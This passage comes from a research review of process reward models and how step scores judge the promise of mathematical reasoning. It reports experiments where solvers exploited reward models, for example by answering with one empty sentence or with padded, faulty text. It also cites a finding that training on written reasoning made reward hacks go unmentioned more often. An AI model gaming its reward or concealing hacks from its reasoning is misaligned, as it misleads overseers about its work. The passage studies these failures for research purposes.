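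The team proved a lower bound on how much one round of training improves the solver. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary widely across the steps the solver would propose, and it falls when they conflict with the solver's own. In the two-openings example, the stronger solver's advantages vary widely but conflict with the weak solver's, because they have the opposite signs. With α = 1, the weak solver's reward is 0.30 − 0.225 = 0.075 for A and 0.02 + 0.225 = 0.245 for B. Any α above about 0.62 favours B. Training would then push the weak solver towards B, which it can hardly use, and this helps only if practice raises its success with B above 30%.

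One safe way to get a prover is to give the same solver K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the solver's chance of success after a step is Q, the prover's is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. For the weak solver, the gap between A and B is 0.28 with one attempt, grows to 0.68 with four, shrinks to 0.52 with 32 and almost disappears with 200. The prover always ranks the openings in the same order as the solver, but it separates them more clearly when K is moderate.

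Experiments with Google's Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters support this. They used a beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. For the smallest model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. For the largest model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the largest model itself. Search with process advantage verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than letting an outcome reward model choose among complete solutions, and it needed between a fifth and two-thirds of the computing power to reach the same accuracy.

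In reinforcement learning, the added reward improved on outcome rewards alone by more than 6% and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The smallest model was the best prover even for the 9-billion-parameter solver. The trained solver also found answers to some problems that the original had failed in 256 attempts. The team attributes this to exploration, since a step that makes progress earns credit even if the rest of the solution fails. Crediting such steps is one requirement for a signal of promise, but the team counted right answers and did not examine which approaches the solver chose.

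Later results were less clear. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, used newer Qwen models to compare ordinary rollout labels with labels that added a prover's advantage. Both kinds of label separated correct steps from incorrect ones about equally well (0.757 with the prover and 0.759 without, where 0.5 is chance). Adding the prover raised the score on another test of step-level judgement from 38.8 to 49.6 and accuracy in choosing solutions from 45.4% to 47.2%, but required 2.38 times as many generated tokens. This comparison concerned PRMs for choosing finished solutions, so it does not contradict the reinforcement learning results.

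Lee and colleagues also tried labels without rollouts. They measured how much a step raises the probability that a language model assigns to the right answer, compared with several wrong ones. These labels used 2% of the tokens and scored 58.8 on the test of step-level judgement. But they were noisy for the first steps of a solution, when the model is still far from an answer, and the score rose to 60.7 when the team used rollouts for the first step. Solvers usually choose a line of attack early, when these labels were least reliable.

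### Sums, products and differences

A search or training algorithm has to combine the scores of many steps, and some ways of combining them favour longer solutions. Suppose one solution has ten steps and another has thirty, and every step scores 0.95.

| Rule | Ten steps | Thirty steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sum | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 |

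If the step scores are added, a solver can triple its reward by padding a solution with correct but empty steps. Multiplying them gives a longer solution a lower score, even when the problem required the extra steps. Taking only the lowest score removes the effect of length, but it also discards the scores of all the other steps.

The right rule depends on what the scores mean. The product makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, but not if the scores are values, because the last value already takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose a solver's chance of success on a hard problem rises from 0.16 to 0.30, then to 0.60 and finally to 1. The product of these values is about 0.03 and the lowest is 0.16, although the solution is right. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts,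 while the product and the lowest score worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or AI judges.

Rewarding each step by the change in value removes the incentive for padding. In the same example, the changes are +0.14, +0.30 and +0.40, which add up to 0.84, the final value minus the first. A step that restates the problem leaves the value unchanged and gets no reward. If a solver goes in a circle, as in the trigonometry example where the double-angle identity led back to the original expression, any gains are cancelled by the time it returns to its starting point.

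This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The designer chooses any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each position. Moving from s to s′ earns an extra reward of

Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

(The general form multiplies Φ(s′) by a discount factor if later rewards count for less.) Over a whole solution, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain in the total. All solutions start from the same problem, so if the potential is also the same at every end point, each solution gets the same total bonus and the best strategy doesn't change. The choice of potential can still speed up or slow down the solver's learning.

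The guarantee can fail if a designer rewards gains but ignores losses, because a solver whose chance of success moves back and forth between 0.3 and 0.5 can earn another 0.2 on every round trip. Errors in a learned value model can also lead to rewards when the chance of success has not risen.

The reward in *Rewarding Progress* doesn't fully have this guarantee either, because its training formula credits each step with the prover's advantage at that step alone. In the two-openings example, the weak solver immediately receives +0.225 for choosing B. Summing the prover's advantages to the end of the solution would cancel this gain, because the weak solver usually fails after B, and when it does, the prover's estimate falls from 0.80 to 0. With the full sum, A keeps its lead of 0.28. The immediate credit encourages the solver to explore B, but it can also lead the solver away from A, the opening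 it is better at.

### What final results can teach in theory

If researchers can compute step scores from final answers, they may not need separate step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies this question mathematically. In its setting, every step has a true reward, but the learner is given only the total for each solution. The learner fits step rewards whose sums match these totals. This resembles working out grocery prices from receipts that show only totals, which is possible with enough receipts for different combinations of items.

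They proved that, with high probability, these estimated rewards predict the performance of a new solver with an error of at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions in the data, |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the data covers the new solver's steps. It is the largest ratio between how often the new solver takes a given step in a given position and how often the same step occurs in that position in the data. If a step appears in half of the new solver's solutions but only 1% of the recorded ones, C is at least 50.

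Researchers had expected a dependence on the corresponding ratio for whole solutions, which can be much larger. If a new solver is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, it can be 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to produce the whole solution. The theorem avoids this ratio and shows that learning from totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

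The result is weaker for language models than it sounds, because it helps most when different solutions pass through the same position, as they do in a board game. In a written solution, the position is everything written so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never share a position after that. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage then essentially reduces to the ratio for whole solutions. Their guarantee for learning from totals also covers only data collected in advance, and they leave learning from fresh attempts to future work. If no solution in the data uses a certain idea, C is infinite for a solver that uses it, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that solver.

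In a second result on rollouts, Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any solver can serve as step rewards without changing which strategy is best, whereas using step values as rewards can lead to a strategy that loses at least a third of the maximum reward. This supports the use of advantages. It is consistent with the finding that only moderately strong provers help, because the theorem is about a solver that has found the best possible strategy under the reward and so can carry out any opening as well as possible. A solver in training is not yet that capable and learns from a limited number of samples, so the choice of prover matters a great deal in practice.

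### The number of tactics left in a proof

Formal theorem proving allows a different measure of promise. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a user advances a proof with short commands called tactics, and the computer checks each one. A search program can therefore try a tactic, compute exactly what remains to be proved, and undo the tactic if the remaining goals look bad.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that proved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its neural network takes what remains to be proved as input, proposes tactics and estimates a value. Each tactic subtracts one point, so unnecessary tactics always lower the score. A value of −12 is an estimate that the proof needs about 12 more tactics.

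When a tactic splits a proof into several parts, AlphaProof counts only the longest. If the parts need 5 and 12 tactics, the value is −12, not −17, so the system can divide a problem into many easy pieces without a large penalty. It uses the values to choose which branches of its search to explore more deeply, and so which lines of attack to pursue.

The network learned the values from its own attempts to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements. Lean could verify any proof it found, so the statements did not need known answers. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems in the test set with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions did not reach this level even with far more search. But the network had learned to propose better tactics as well as to estimate values, so the improvement cannot be credited to its judgement of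 promise alone.

Such estimates can also help people. *LeanProgress* (2025) trains a model to predict how many steps remain and shows the prediction next to suggested tactics. If the number hasn't fallen for some time, the user has a reason to reconsider the approach, which Schoenfeld's first pair of students never did.

The number of remaining tactics and the chance of success may rank two routes in opposite orders. A short route that depends on a risky lemma has fewer tactics left than a long route that is certain to work, but it is less likely to succeed. Length matters more when the solver has little effort left.

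### Ideas the solver cannot yet use

A rollout can credit an idea only if the solver manages to make use of it. In the two-openings example, more rollouts by the weak solver would only confirm that B's chance of success is 2%. If the chance were zero, every attempt would fail. Gan and colleagues point out that common training methods that compare attempts on the same problem get no learning signal from a group in which all attempts fail. Rollouts could therefore teach a solver to keep using the methods it already has, much as familiar solutions kept Saariluoma's chess players from finding better ones.

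With the stronger solver as the prover, B has an advantage of +0.225, so the weak solver can earn credit for choosing B long before it can finish the argument. Giving the same solver several attempts does not achieve this, because the ranking of the openings stays the same and an idea with no chance of success still has none after 200 attempts. The prover needs an ability that the solver lacks but can acquire. If the solver cannot acquire that ability, it will learn to start arguments that it cannot complete.

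Search can help even without a second model. Suppose the weak solver usually fails after B because it finds the right next step only 2.5% of the time, but succeeds 80% of the time from there. Its overall chance of success is 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02. If it instead samples 40 possible next steps, it has about a 64% chance of including the right one. When the right step is included, rollouts from each step would show that it is far better than the rest, and the solver can spend its remaining effort there. With enough effort to search this way, B becomes the more promising opening for the same solver.

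AlphaProof goes further and changes the solver while the solver is working on a problem. For the hardest problems, it generates simpler, more general and otherwise related versions and trains on them before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues report that, compared with 12 hours of search on one of Google's AI chips, this raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. It also took far more computing power, up to hundreds of chip-days per problem. Such training can make an approach usable that the solver couldn't carry out at first, so a low initial value is a poor reason to rule the approach out for good.

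These replies all require that some available solver eventually succeeds and that a program can recognise the success. In research, the first person to propose a useful concept may not be able to prove anything with it, and others may take years to do so. Rollouts run when the concept was proposed would give it a value of zero, even if an experienced mathematician thought it promising.

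## What step scorers respond to and what solvers learn from them

Step labels show which steps deserve a high score, but not why. A PRM trained on them may learn to recognise sound mathematics, or it may learn features of the text that usually accompany it, such as tidy formatting. Ordinary solutions rarely reveal which it has learned, so researchers have changed one feature of a solution at a time and trained solvers to maximise PRM scores. Most of this work tests whether PRMs recognise correct steps, and little of it tests whether they recognise promising ones.

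### Plans in words, calculations in symbols

A solver usually states its plan in words and carries it out in formulas. *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) split each step into these two parts. One copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote an instruction for the next step without calculating anything, and another copy did the calculation. A tree search with 500 rounds per problem estimated how likely each step was to lead to the right answer. The team then trained PRMs on pairs of steps whose estimates differed by more than 0.7.

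They trained four kinds of PRM, each given different parts of the solution. To test a PRM, they had the solver propose five candidates for each step and continue from the one the PRM scored highest. Without a PRM, the solver got 31.2% of the competition problems in MATH right. The table gives its accuracy with PRMs built on two base models.

| What the PRM received | DeepSeek-Math base | Qwen2 base |
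|---|---:|---:|
| All words and formulas so far | 38.6% | 35.6% |
| All formulas so far | 39.6% | 35.1% |
| The latest formula only | 37.5% | 33.1% |
| Everything so far and the next instruction, without its calculation | 31.0% | 31.4% |

Leaving out the words made no significant difference. With the DeepSeek-Math base, the latest formula alone gave most of the gain. Ma and colleagues conclude that PRMs can judge whether formulas follow from one another but have difficulty when the same logic is written in words.

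The PRMs in the last row come closest to judging promise, because they scored an idea before the solver carried it out. They hardly raised accuracy on the competition problems. On grade-school word problems they raised it slightly more, from 78.5% to 79.4% with one base model and to 81.7% with the other.

The mathematicians who played out approaches in their heads could reject an idea before the calculation, and these PRMs mostly could not. For example, two possible instructions for simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100° are "use the double-angle identity again" and "write 20° as 30° − 10°". Before the calculation, a PRM has only these two instructions to compare. Afterwards, it can compare an expression that leads back to the start with one in which the cosines cancel.

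The experiment was a hard test for the PRMs in the last row. A good instruction could get a low value because the solver then miscalculated, and the PRM did not receive the calculation that would have explained it. Each instruction also covered only one step, so many candidates probably belonged to the same line of attack. A larger model with cleaner labels might do better. But a PRM that performs well on finished steps may be learning almost everything from the formulas, and a plan such as "look for a counterexample" contains no formulas.

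One of the formula-only PRMs also helped a much larger solver, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose accuracy on the competition problems rose from 48.5% to 54.1%. The PRM's labels came from the small solver's attempts. Since how promising a step is depends on the solver, the simplest explanation is that the PRM had learned to recognise correct mathematics, which is the same for both solvers. The steps that give one solver a better chance of success may also tend to do so for the other.

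### Scoring the text of reasoning models

A PRM meant to teach control has to work on the long traces that reasoning models write before answering, because those traces include decisions to abandon an approach, which rarely appear in a clean solution.

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues at Qwen with three reasoning models and four ordinary mathematics models. Each model proposed five continuations at every step, and the PRM picked one. This raised the scores of all four ordinary models on all three problem sets. Mathstral-7B, for example, went from 40% to 54.6% on the set of 500 competition problems.

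The reasoning models got worse in eight of nine cases, mostly by a few percentage points or less. On the same 500 problems, Qwen3-8B fell from 74% to 72.8%. In the ninth case, a reasoning model based on Llama rose from 24% to 41.5% on olympiad-level problems. This gain is hard to reconcile with Dontsov and colleagues' conclusion that the PRM consistently fails to help such models.

To find out what the PRM responds to, the team tried to predict its score from each layer's activations (the numbers that layer passes to the next) using a linear formula. For ordinary solutions, this worked well only in the second half of the network, after much processing. For reasoning traces, it already worked fairly well at the second layer, which suggests that the PRM bases much of their score on superficial features.

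They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features that each respond to a particular kind of text. In one middle layer, 50 features responded much more strongly to the reasoning models' text than to the ordinary models'. Ten of these responded to mathematical content, such as equations or words like "remainder". The other 40 responded to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters.

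The team selected features that distinguish two kinds of text with different formatting, so formatting features were likely to be among them. A feature can also respond to formatting without affecting the score. For both reasons, the 80% figure doesn't mean that formatting determines 80% of the score. To show that a feature affects the score, researchers would have to change the feature and measure the score again.

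The PRM's training may also be part of the explanation, along with unfamiliar formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained this PRM to find the first wrong step in a solution, and a trace that explores several ideas will contain steps that turn out to be wrong. If the PRM favours continuations that look free of error, it may steer the solver away from useful attempts. The experiment cannot separate this cause from unfamiliar formatting.

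### Rewording, padding and broken logic

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made some edits to solutions that should change a PRM's score and others that should not. They tested the Qwen PRM and one of the same size from the developer Skywork. The Qwen PRM looks for the first wrong step, while the Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, so it is closer to a measure of promise. Both give scores between 0 and 1. The table shows the average change in score after each kind of edit.

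| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changed the scores, as should be the case with a good PRM. The PRMs were much less consistent at detecting broken logic. One edit added the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, which nothing in the problem justified. Edits like this lowered the score by an average of 0.78 with one PRM and only 0.15 with the other.

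The last two rows are relevant to whether PRMs judge promise. If the solver has to find the length of a rope, a solution about the distance someone walks to work has almost no chance of being right, however good its arithmetic. A PRM that estimated the chance of success should give it a score close to zero. Skywork's average fell by only 0.20, though some of the solutions may have had low scores to begin with.

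The Qwen PRM's scores hardly changed when the question was removed. This can be reasonable for a PRM that detects errors, since 3 + 3 = 6 is correct whatever the question was. But a step is promising only in relation to a goal, so a PRM that gives nearly the same score without the question is not measuring promise, unless it can infer the question from the solution.

Rewording is also a mild test of style. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) inserted whole steps that only repeated or rechecked earlier ones. It worked with 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate error. The extra steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. Because this is a relative increase, a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts, and the figure may include many changes too small to matter.

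Shihab and colleagues also rearranged steps without breaking the logic, for example by swapping two calculations that don't depend on each other. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, which learned from rollouts, was the most sensitive. The correlation between its scores and correctness fell by 0.152 from 0.381. Adding words such as "clearly" also distorted scores. A solver could earn a higher score from some PRMs by restating what it already knows, much as Schoenfeld's students could be busy for 20 minutes without making progress.

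### Plausible steps that are wrong

PRMs accept incorrect steps much more often than they reject correct ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that the Qwen PRM accepted 69.3% of the incorrect steps in the PRMBench test but rejected fewer than 5% of the correct ones. They attribute this partly to the training data. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are, so a PRM that usually answers "correct" will usually agree with the labels.

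They argue that accepting wrong steps (false positives) does more harm than rejecting correct ones (false negatives). Their proof concerns a simplified form of best-of-N selection, in which the PRM accepts or rejects each solution and the final choice falls on one of the accepted solutions. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct and α the share of wrong solutions that the PRM accepts. If it accepts every correct solution, then with more and more samples the chance of choosing a correct one approaches

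p / (p + (1 − p)α).

Suppose that 10% of the solutions are correct. If the PRM accepts all of these and 30% of the wrong ones, only 27% of the solutions it accepts will be correct, and more sampling can't raise that limit. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, the limit is 53%. But a PRM that accepts no wrong solutions will find a correct one given enough samples, even if it rejects half of the correct ones.

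To reduce false positives, Agrawal and colleagues trained a PRM called PRISM on pairs of next steps from the same position to score the correct step above the incorrect one. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The team raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solutions as incorrect next steps, since they came too early. PRISM accepted 47.1% of the incorrect steps in PRMBench, down from 69.3%, but it also rejected 12.7% of the correct steps, up from 4.3%.

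Comparing steps from the same position is a good way to label how promising they are. However, these pairs are meant to contrast correct steps with incorrect ones, so they contain little information about which of two correct steps to prefer. Treating later steps as wrong could also lead the PRM to penalise useful leaps, for example when a solver writes down the decisive substitution before explaining why it will work.

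False negatives also matter more when a PRM judges promise than the proof suggests, because solvers rarely propose unusual ideas. OpenAI's samples for the tan 100° + 4 sin 100° problem contained only about two correct solutions. If a PRM independently rejects each with probability one half, it will reject both a quarter of the time. In reinforcement learning, low scores for an unusual approach make the solver less likely to propose it again, perhaps before the solver has learned to use it.

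### Solvers trained only on PRM scores

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a solver with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, using only PRM scores as its reward. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the solver writes several solutions to the same problem and becomes more likely to produce text like the solutions that score above the group's average. They did one training run with a small Skywork PRM and another with the Qwen PRM.

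With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The solver learned to write elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. This solver answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Each solver exploited what its PRM measured. The Qwen PRM detects errors, and a sentence without any mathematics contains none. A human labeller following OpenAI's instructions might have rated the same sentence "Okay", meaning harmless but without progress. A PRM that measured promise accurately would have scored the sentence close to zero, the solver's actual chance of success on these problems. The Skywork PRM is supposed to estimate that chance, but its solver produced text that raised the estimate without making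 success more likely.

To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the team reworded the trained solver's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it is not evidence of better reasoning because accuracy had stayed near zero during training.

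Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02, about an eighth as much. The PRM's size may explain some of the difference. But a bias toward certain phrases may also barely affect the scores of ordinary solutions, where those phrases are rare, and affect scores greatly once a solver has learned to use them constantly. If so, testing a PRM on existing text would underestimate how easily a solver can exploit it.

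The solver in this experiment could solve almost no AIME problems to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall and perhaps little chance to rise. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used easier problems, training a solver of the same size on MATH with the product of the Qwen PRM's step scores as its reward. It then solved 31.2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 71.1% for a solver trained by checking final answers. Replacing the ordinary PRM with PRISM raised accuracy to 42.5%, so fewer false positives helped, but the solver was still far behind the one trained by checking final answers.

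Training on PRM scores harmed a solver with 7 billion parameters much less. It solved 92.0% of the same problems after training on PRM scores and 92.3% after training on answers. Perhaps more of its high-scoring solutions were correct from the start, so training would be less likely to push it towards empty or faulty text. PRM rewards also helped the solver in *Math-Shepherd* and the one that Rahman and colleagues trained, where the reward was an overall verdict.

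The PRMs that failed these tests were small models with publicly available weights, mostly with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A much larger PRM, or one that writes out its reasoning before scoring, might be harder to exploit. However, DeepSeek-AI, which has far more computing power, used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether for outcomes or steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company had seen solvers exploit such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have required a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

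*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists two more reasons DeepSeek gave for abandoning PRMs. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also gave up on search guided by a value model, which comes closer than a PRM to measuring promise. It found the value model hard to train well enough for the solver to keep improving through search. AlphaProof did learn useful values, but it had the advantage that the remaining goals are stated exactly in Lean.

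DeepSeek instead rewarded correct answers and a required format. In the first version of the system, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. A solver can therefore improve this much without step rewards, though good step rewards might still have helped. A solver trained this way can also learn to choose better approaches, as long as those choices lead to more right answers.

Training on written reasoning can hide a behaviour without stopping it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, in which the training signal acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Wording associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer, but the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A PRM that gives low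 scores to doubts or failed attempts could similarly teach a solver to leave them out of its reasoning, which would remove the evidence needed to judge its control.

### Matching the steps of a known solution

A designer can avoid a learned PRM by comparing the solver's steps with a reference solution. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) did this in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* with a very small solver (0.5 billion parameters) on grade-school word problems. The process reward was the share of the solver's steps whose calculations matched the reference, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

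The solver trained only on process rewards reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for the one trained only on outcome rewards. An equal mixture of the two gave 57.4%, and a mixture with 10% process reward gave 49.3%, worse than outcome rewards alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The process-trained solver was more accurate than the outcome-trained solver, but its reasoning was worse. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained solver. The paper's abstract claims the opposite. The process-trained solver's solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions. Training on a mixture of 90% process reward and 10% outcome reward produced the most valid reasoning, at 60%.

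Solvers can't easily exploit this reward through writing style, because a program checks the numbers. It works for word problems where most solutions need the same few calculations. On harder problems, it would reward the solver for following one known method and give little reward for a different valid method or a sensible attempt that failed. The reward therefore doesn't indicate how promising an alternative is.

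### Keeping the final answer in the reward

One way to make a PRM harder to exploit is to use only the lowest step score as the reward, so that a solver gains nothing by surrounding a bad step with many good ones. But when Tiwari and colleagues used this rule with the Qwen PRM, the solver still learned to write only one empty sentence, because a solution with no mathematical steps has no bad step to lower its score.

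Another possible rule is to award step scores only when the final answer is right. Neither solver in that experiment would have earned much under this rule, since they almost never reached a right answer. But the rule has a serious drawback for teaching solvers to recognise promising approaches, because a solver that makes a sensible choice and then fails gets no credit, just as under ordinary outcome supervision.

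VeriGate does the reverse and uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong. The reason lies in how GRPO computes its training signal. If a solution gets reward r, its weight in training is

(r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If one of four solutions is right, it gets a weight of about 1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the solver learns nothing. This happens often on hard problems. A solver with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight attempts about 43% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter solver failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH.

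When a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate trains on the answers alone. When all the answers are wrong, it scores each step by adding the PRM's scores for that step and every later one, then compares these sums across the group. This gives a step credit for what follows it, but adding up scores could favour longer solutions. The table shows the small solver's accuracy with different rewards.

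| Reward | AMC | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final answers only | 15.1% | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of PRM scores only | 3.6% | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product of PRM scores when all answers are wrong, otherwise answers | 25.3% | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate's step sums only | 7.2% | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| VeriGate | 27.7% | 72.1% | 41.6% |

Restricting the PRM to groups with no right answers prevented most of the damage, whichever way the team combined the scores. The clearest benefit over checking answers alone was on problems from the AMC, another American school competition. The gains on the other two sets were small, and an improved version of GRPO that used only answers scored 44.4% on MATH-500, higher than VeriGate.

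It is less clear what the solver learned from the PRM on problems it could not solve. On a selection of these, Agrawal and colleagues compared VeriGate with training on the product of PRM scores alone. The solver trained on the product averaged 0.508 from the Qwen PRM, which had supplied its reward, but only 0.033 from the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. The VeriGate solver averaged 0.201 and 0.142 respectively, so its solutions were evidently less tailored to one PRM's scoring. But both solvers answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so VeriGate's higher *Math-Shepherd* score may reflect sounder partial solutions or only a style that both PRMs score highly.

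VeriGate also relies on the PRM for groups with no right answers, which come mostly from hard problems, where the PRM is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the Qwen PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores.

Even with perfect scores for correctness, this method would not necessarily teach a solver which openings are promising. In the earlier example, the weak solver succeeds 30% of the time after opening A and 2% of the time after opening B. Eight attempts can easily all fail, especially if most of them start with B, and VeriGate then uses the PRM's scores. Both openings are correct, so a PRM that only detects errors scores both highly, and any difference in training comes from later steps. To score A above B at the opening itself, the PRM would have to estimate this solver's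 chances after each one, which is the kind of judgement that the next-step PRMs of Ma and colleagues largely failed to learn.

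## Whether models' reasoning shows expert control or only its outward form

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned largely from whether their final answers were right, yet their traces resemble recordings of people thinking aloud. A model tries an idea, writes "wait", and starts again. Such remarks may accompany real decisions about which approach to pursue, or may only be a way of writing that the model has learned. Researchers have investigated this by coding traces with the categories Schoenfeld used for his students, and by changing how models behave to see whether they solve more problems.

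### Schoenfeld's episodes in machine reasoning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, studied DeepSeek-R1's responses to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Trained annotators labelled the 3,087 sentences in 38 responses by hand. They used Schoenfeld's six kinds of episode and a seventh, monitoring, for remarks such as "But wait, hold on." They also labelled whole paragraphs, because a sentence that plans how to check an answer counts as planning but can be part of a longer passage of verifying.

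In these responses, analysing often followed reading, and implementing often followed planning. Li and colleagues see a strong resemblance to human behaviour in this pattern. But almost any orderly solution follows this order, and SAT questions are easy enough that a solver rarely has to abandon an approach.

In December 2025, a second study from the same university, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues), used much harder problems. The researchers gave 15 models 100 olympiad-level problems, which produced 410,991 sentences of output. They added an eighth label for stating the final answer. GPT-5 labelled the sentences using a guidebook and the preceding text, and had to justify each label.

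GPT-5 gave the same label as human coders to 86% of 7,067 sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 matched the annotators on 68% of all sentences and 81% of those in a smaller test portion. GPT-5 was less reliable on monitoring, the category closest to control. It labelled 72% of the monitoring sentences as monitoring and another 12% as verifying.

The labels also correlate closely with wording. Sentences labelled exploring tend to contain words like "maybe" and "suspect", and those labelled monitoring tend to contain words like "confusing" and "messy". A model can write that an approach is getting messy and then continue with it as before.

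The coding separates reasoning models from ordinary ones. Exploring made up 9% of DeepSeek-R1's text and verifying 10%, compared with 1% and 3% for Qwen-2.5-32B, which answers without a long trace. Some companies show only their reasoning models' final responses, which look much like ordinary models' work. Exploring makes up 1% of what o3-mini shows, for example. Most of the evidence on how models choose approaches therefore comes from models with open traces, which are usually not the strongest available.

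### Exploring, monitoring and right answers

To find which patterns are associated with correct answers, Li and colleagues described each of 500 traces from five open reasoning models by 75 numbers: three measures of length, the share of text in each of the eight categories, and the frequency of each of the 64 possible transitions from one category to the next. They then used logistic regression to predict from these numbers whether the answer was correct. The table shows some of the largest coefficients.

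| Feature of the trace | Coefficient |
|---|---:|
| Exploring followed by monitoring | +0.41 |
| Exploring followed by analysing | +0.31 |
| Monitoring followed by analysing | +0.28 |
| Total length | −0.36 |
| Exploring followed by answering | −0.41 |
| Exploring followed by verifying | −0.45 |
| Share of exploring | −0.54 |

With everything else equal, a one-unit rise in a feature multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.5 if its coefficient is +0.41, and by about 0.58 if its coefficient is −0.54. Traces tend to succeed when exploration is followed by a check on progress, and to fail when exploration continues or leads straight to an answer, which fits Schoenfeld's account.

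The regression did not include the difficulty of the problem, which can produce the same correlation by itself, so it is not enough reason to reward solvers for the first pattern and penalise the second. Suppose a solver spends 5% of its text exploring on easy problems and gets 90% of them right, and spends 20% exploring on hard problems and gets 30% right. Exploring then correlates with wrong answers, but it may be the solver's only way of finding an approach to the hard problems, in which case penalising it would make the solver worse at them. Trace length captures some of this difference in difficulty, but probably not all of it.

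Differences between the five models could mislead in a similar way. If the best model also writes more monitoring remarks, these remarks will predict success even if they don't contribute to it.

Rewarding solvers for following exploration with monitoring would also change the behaviour being measured. A solver could raise its count by adding "Hmm, is this getting anywhere?" after every exploratory sentence, without changing the mathematics. Solvers trained on PRM scores have already learned to earn reward through phrasing. The reward would also depend on telling monitoring from verifying, which is a bad sign after exploring, and GPT-5 sometimes confused the two.

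Li and colleagues call the regression a diagnostic case study, though they suggest that training could shape such patterns directly. Testing whether that would help requires experiments that change the behaviour.

### A small model with its teacher's profile

Distillation trains a small model to imitate text written by a larger one. Li and colleagues categorised text from three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of text in each category for R1, the largest and smallest of these distilled versions, and GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model.

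| Episode | DeepSeek-R1 | Copy, 32 billion | Copy, 1.5 billion | GPT-4o |
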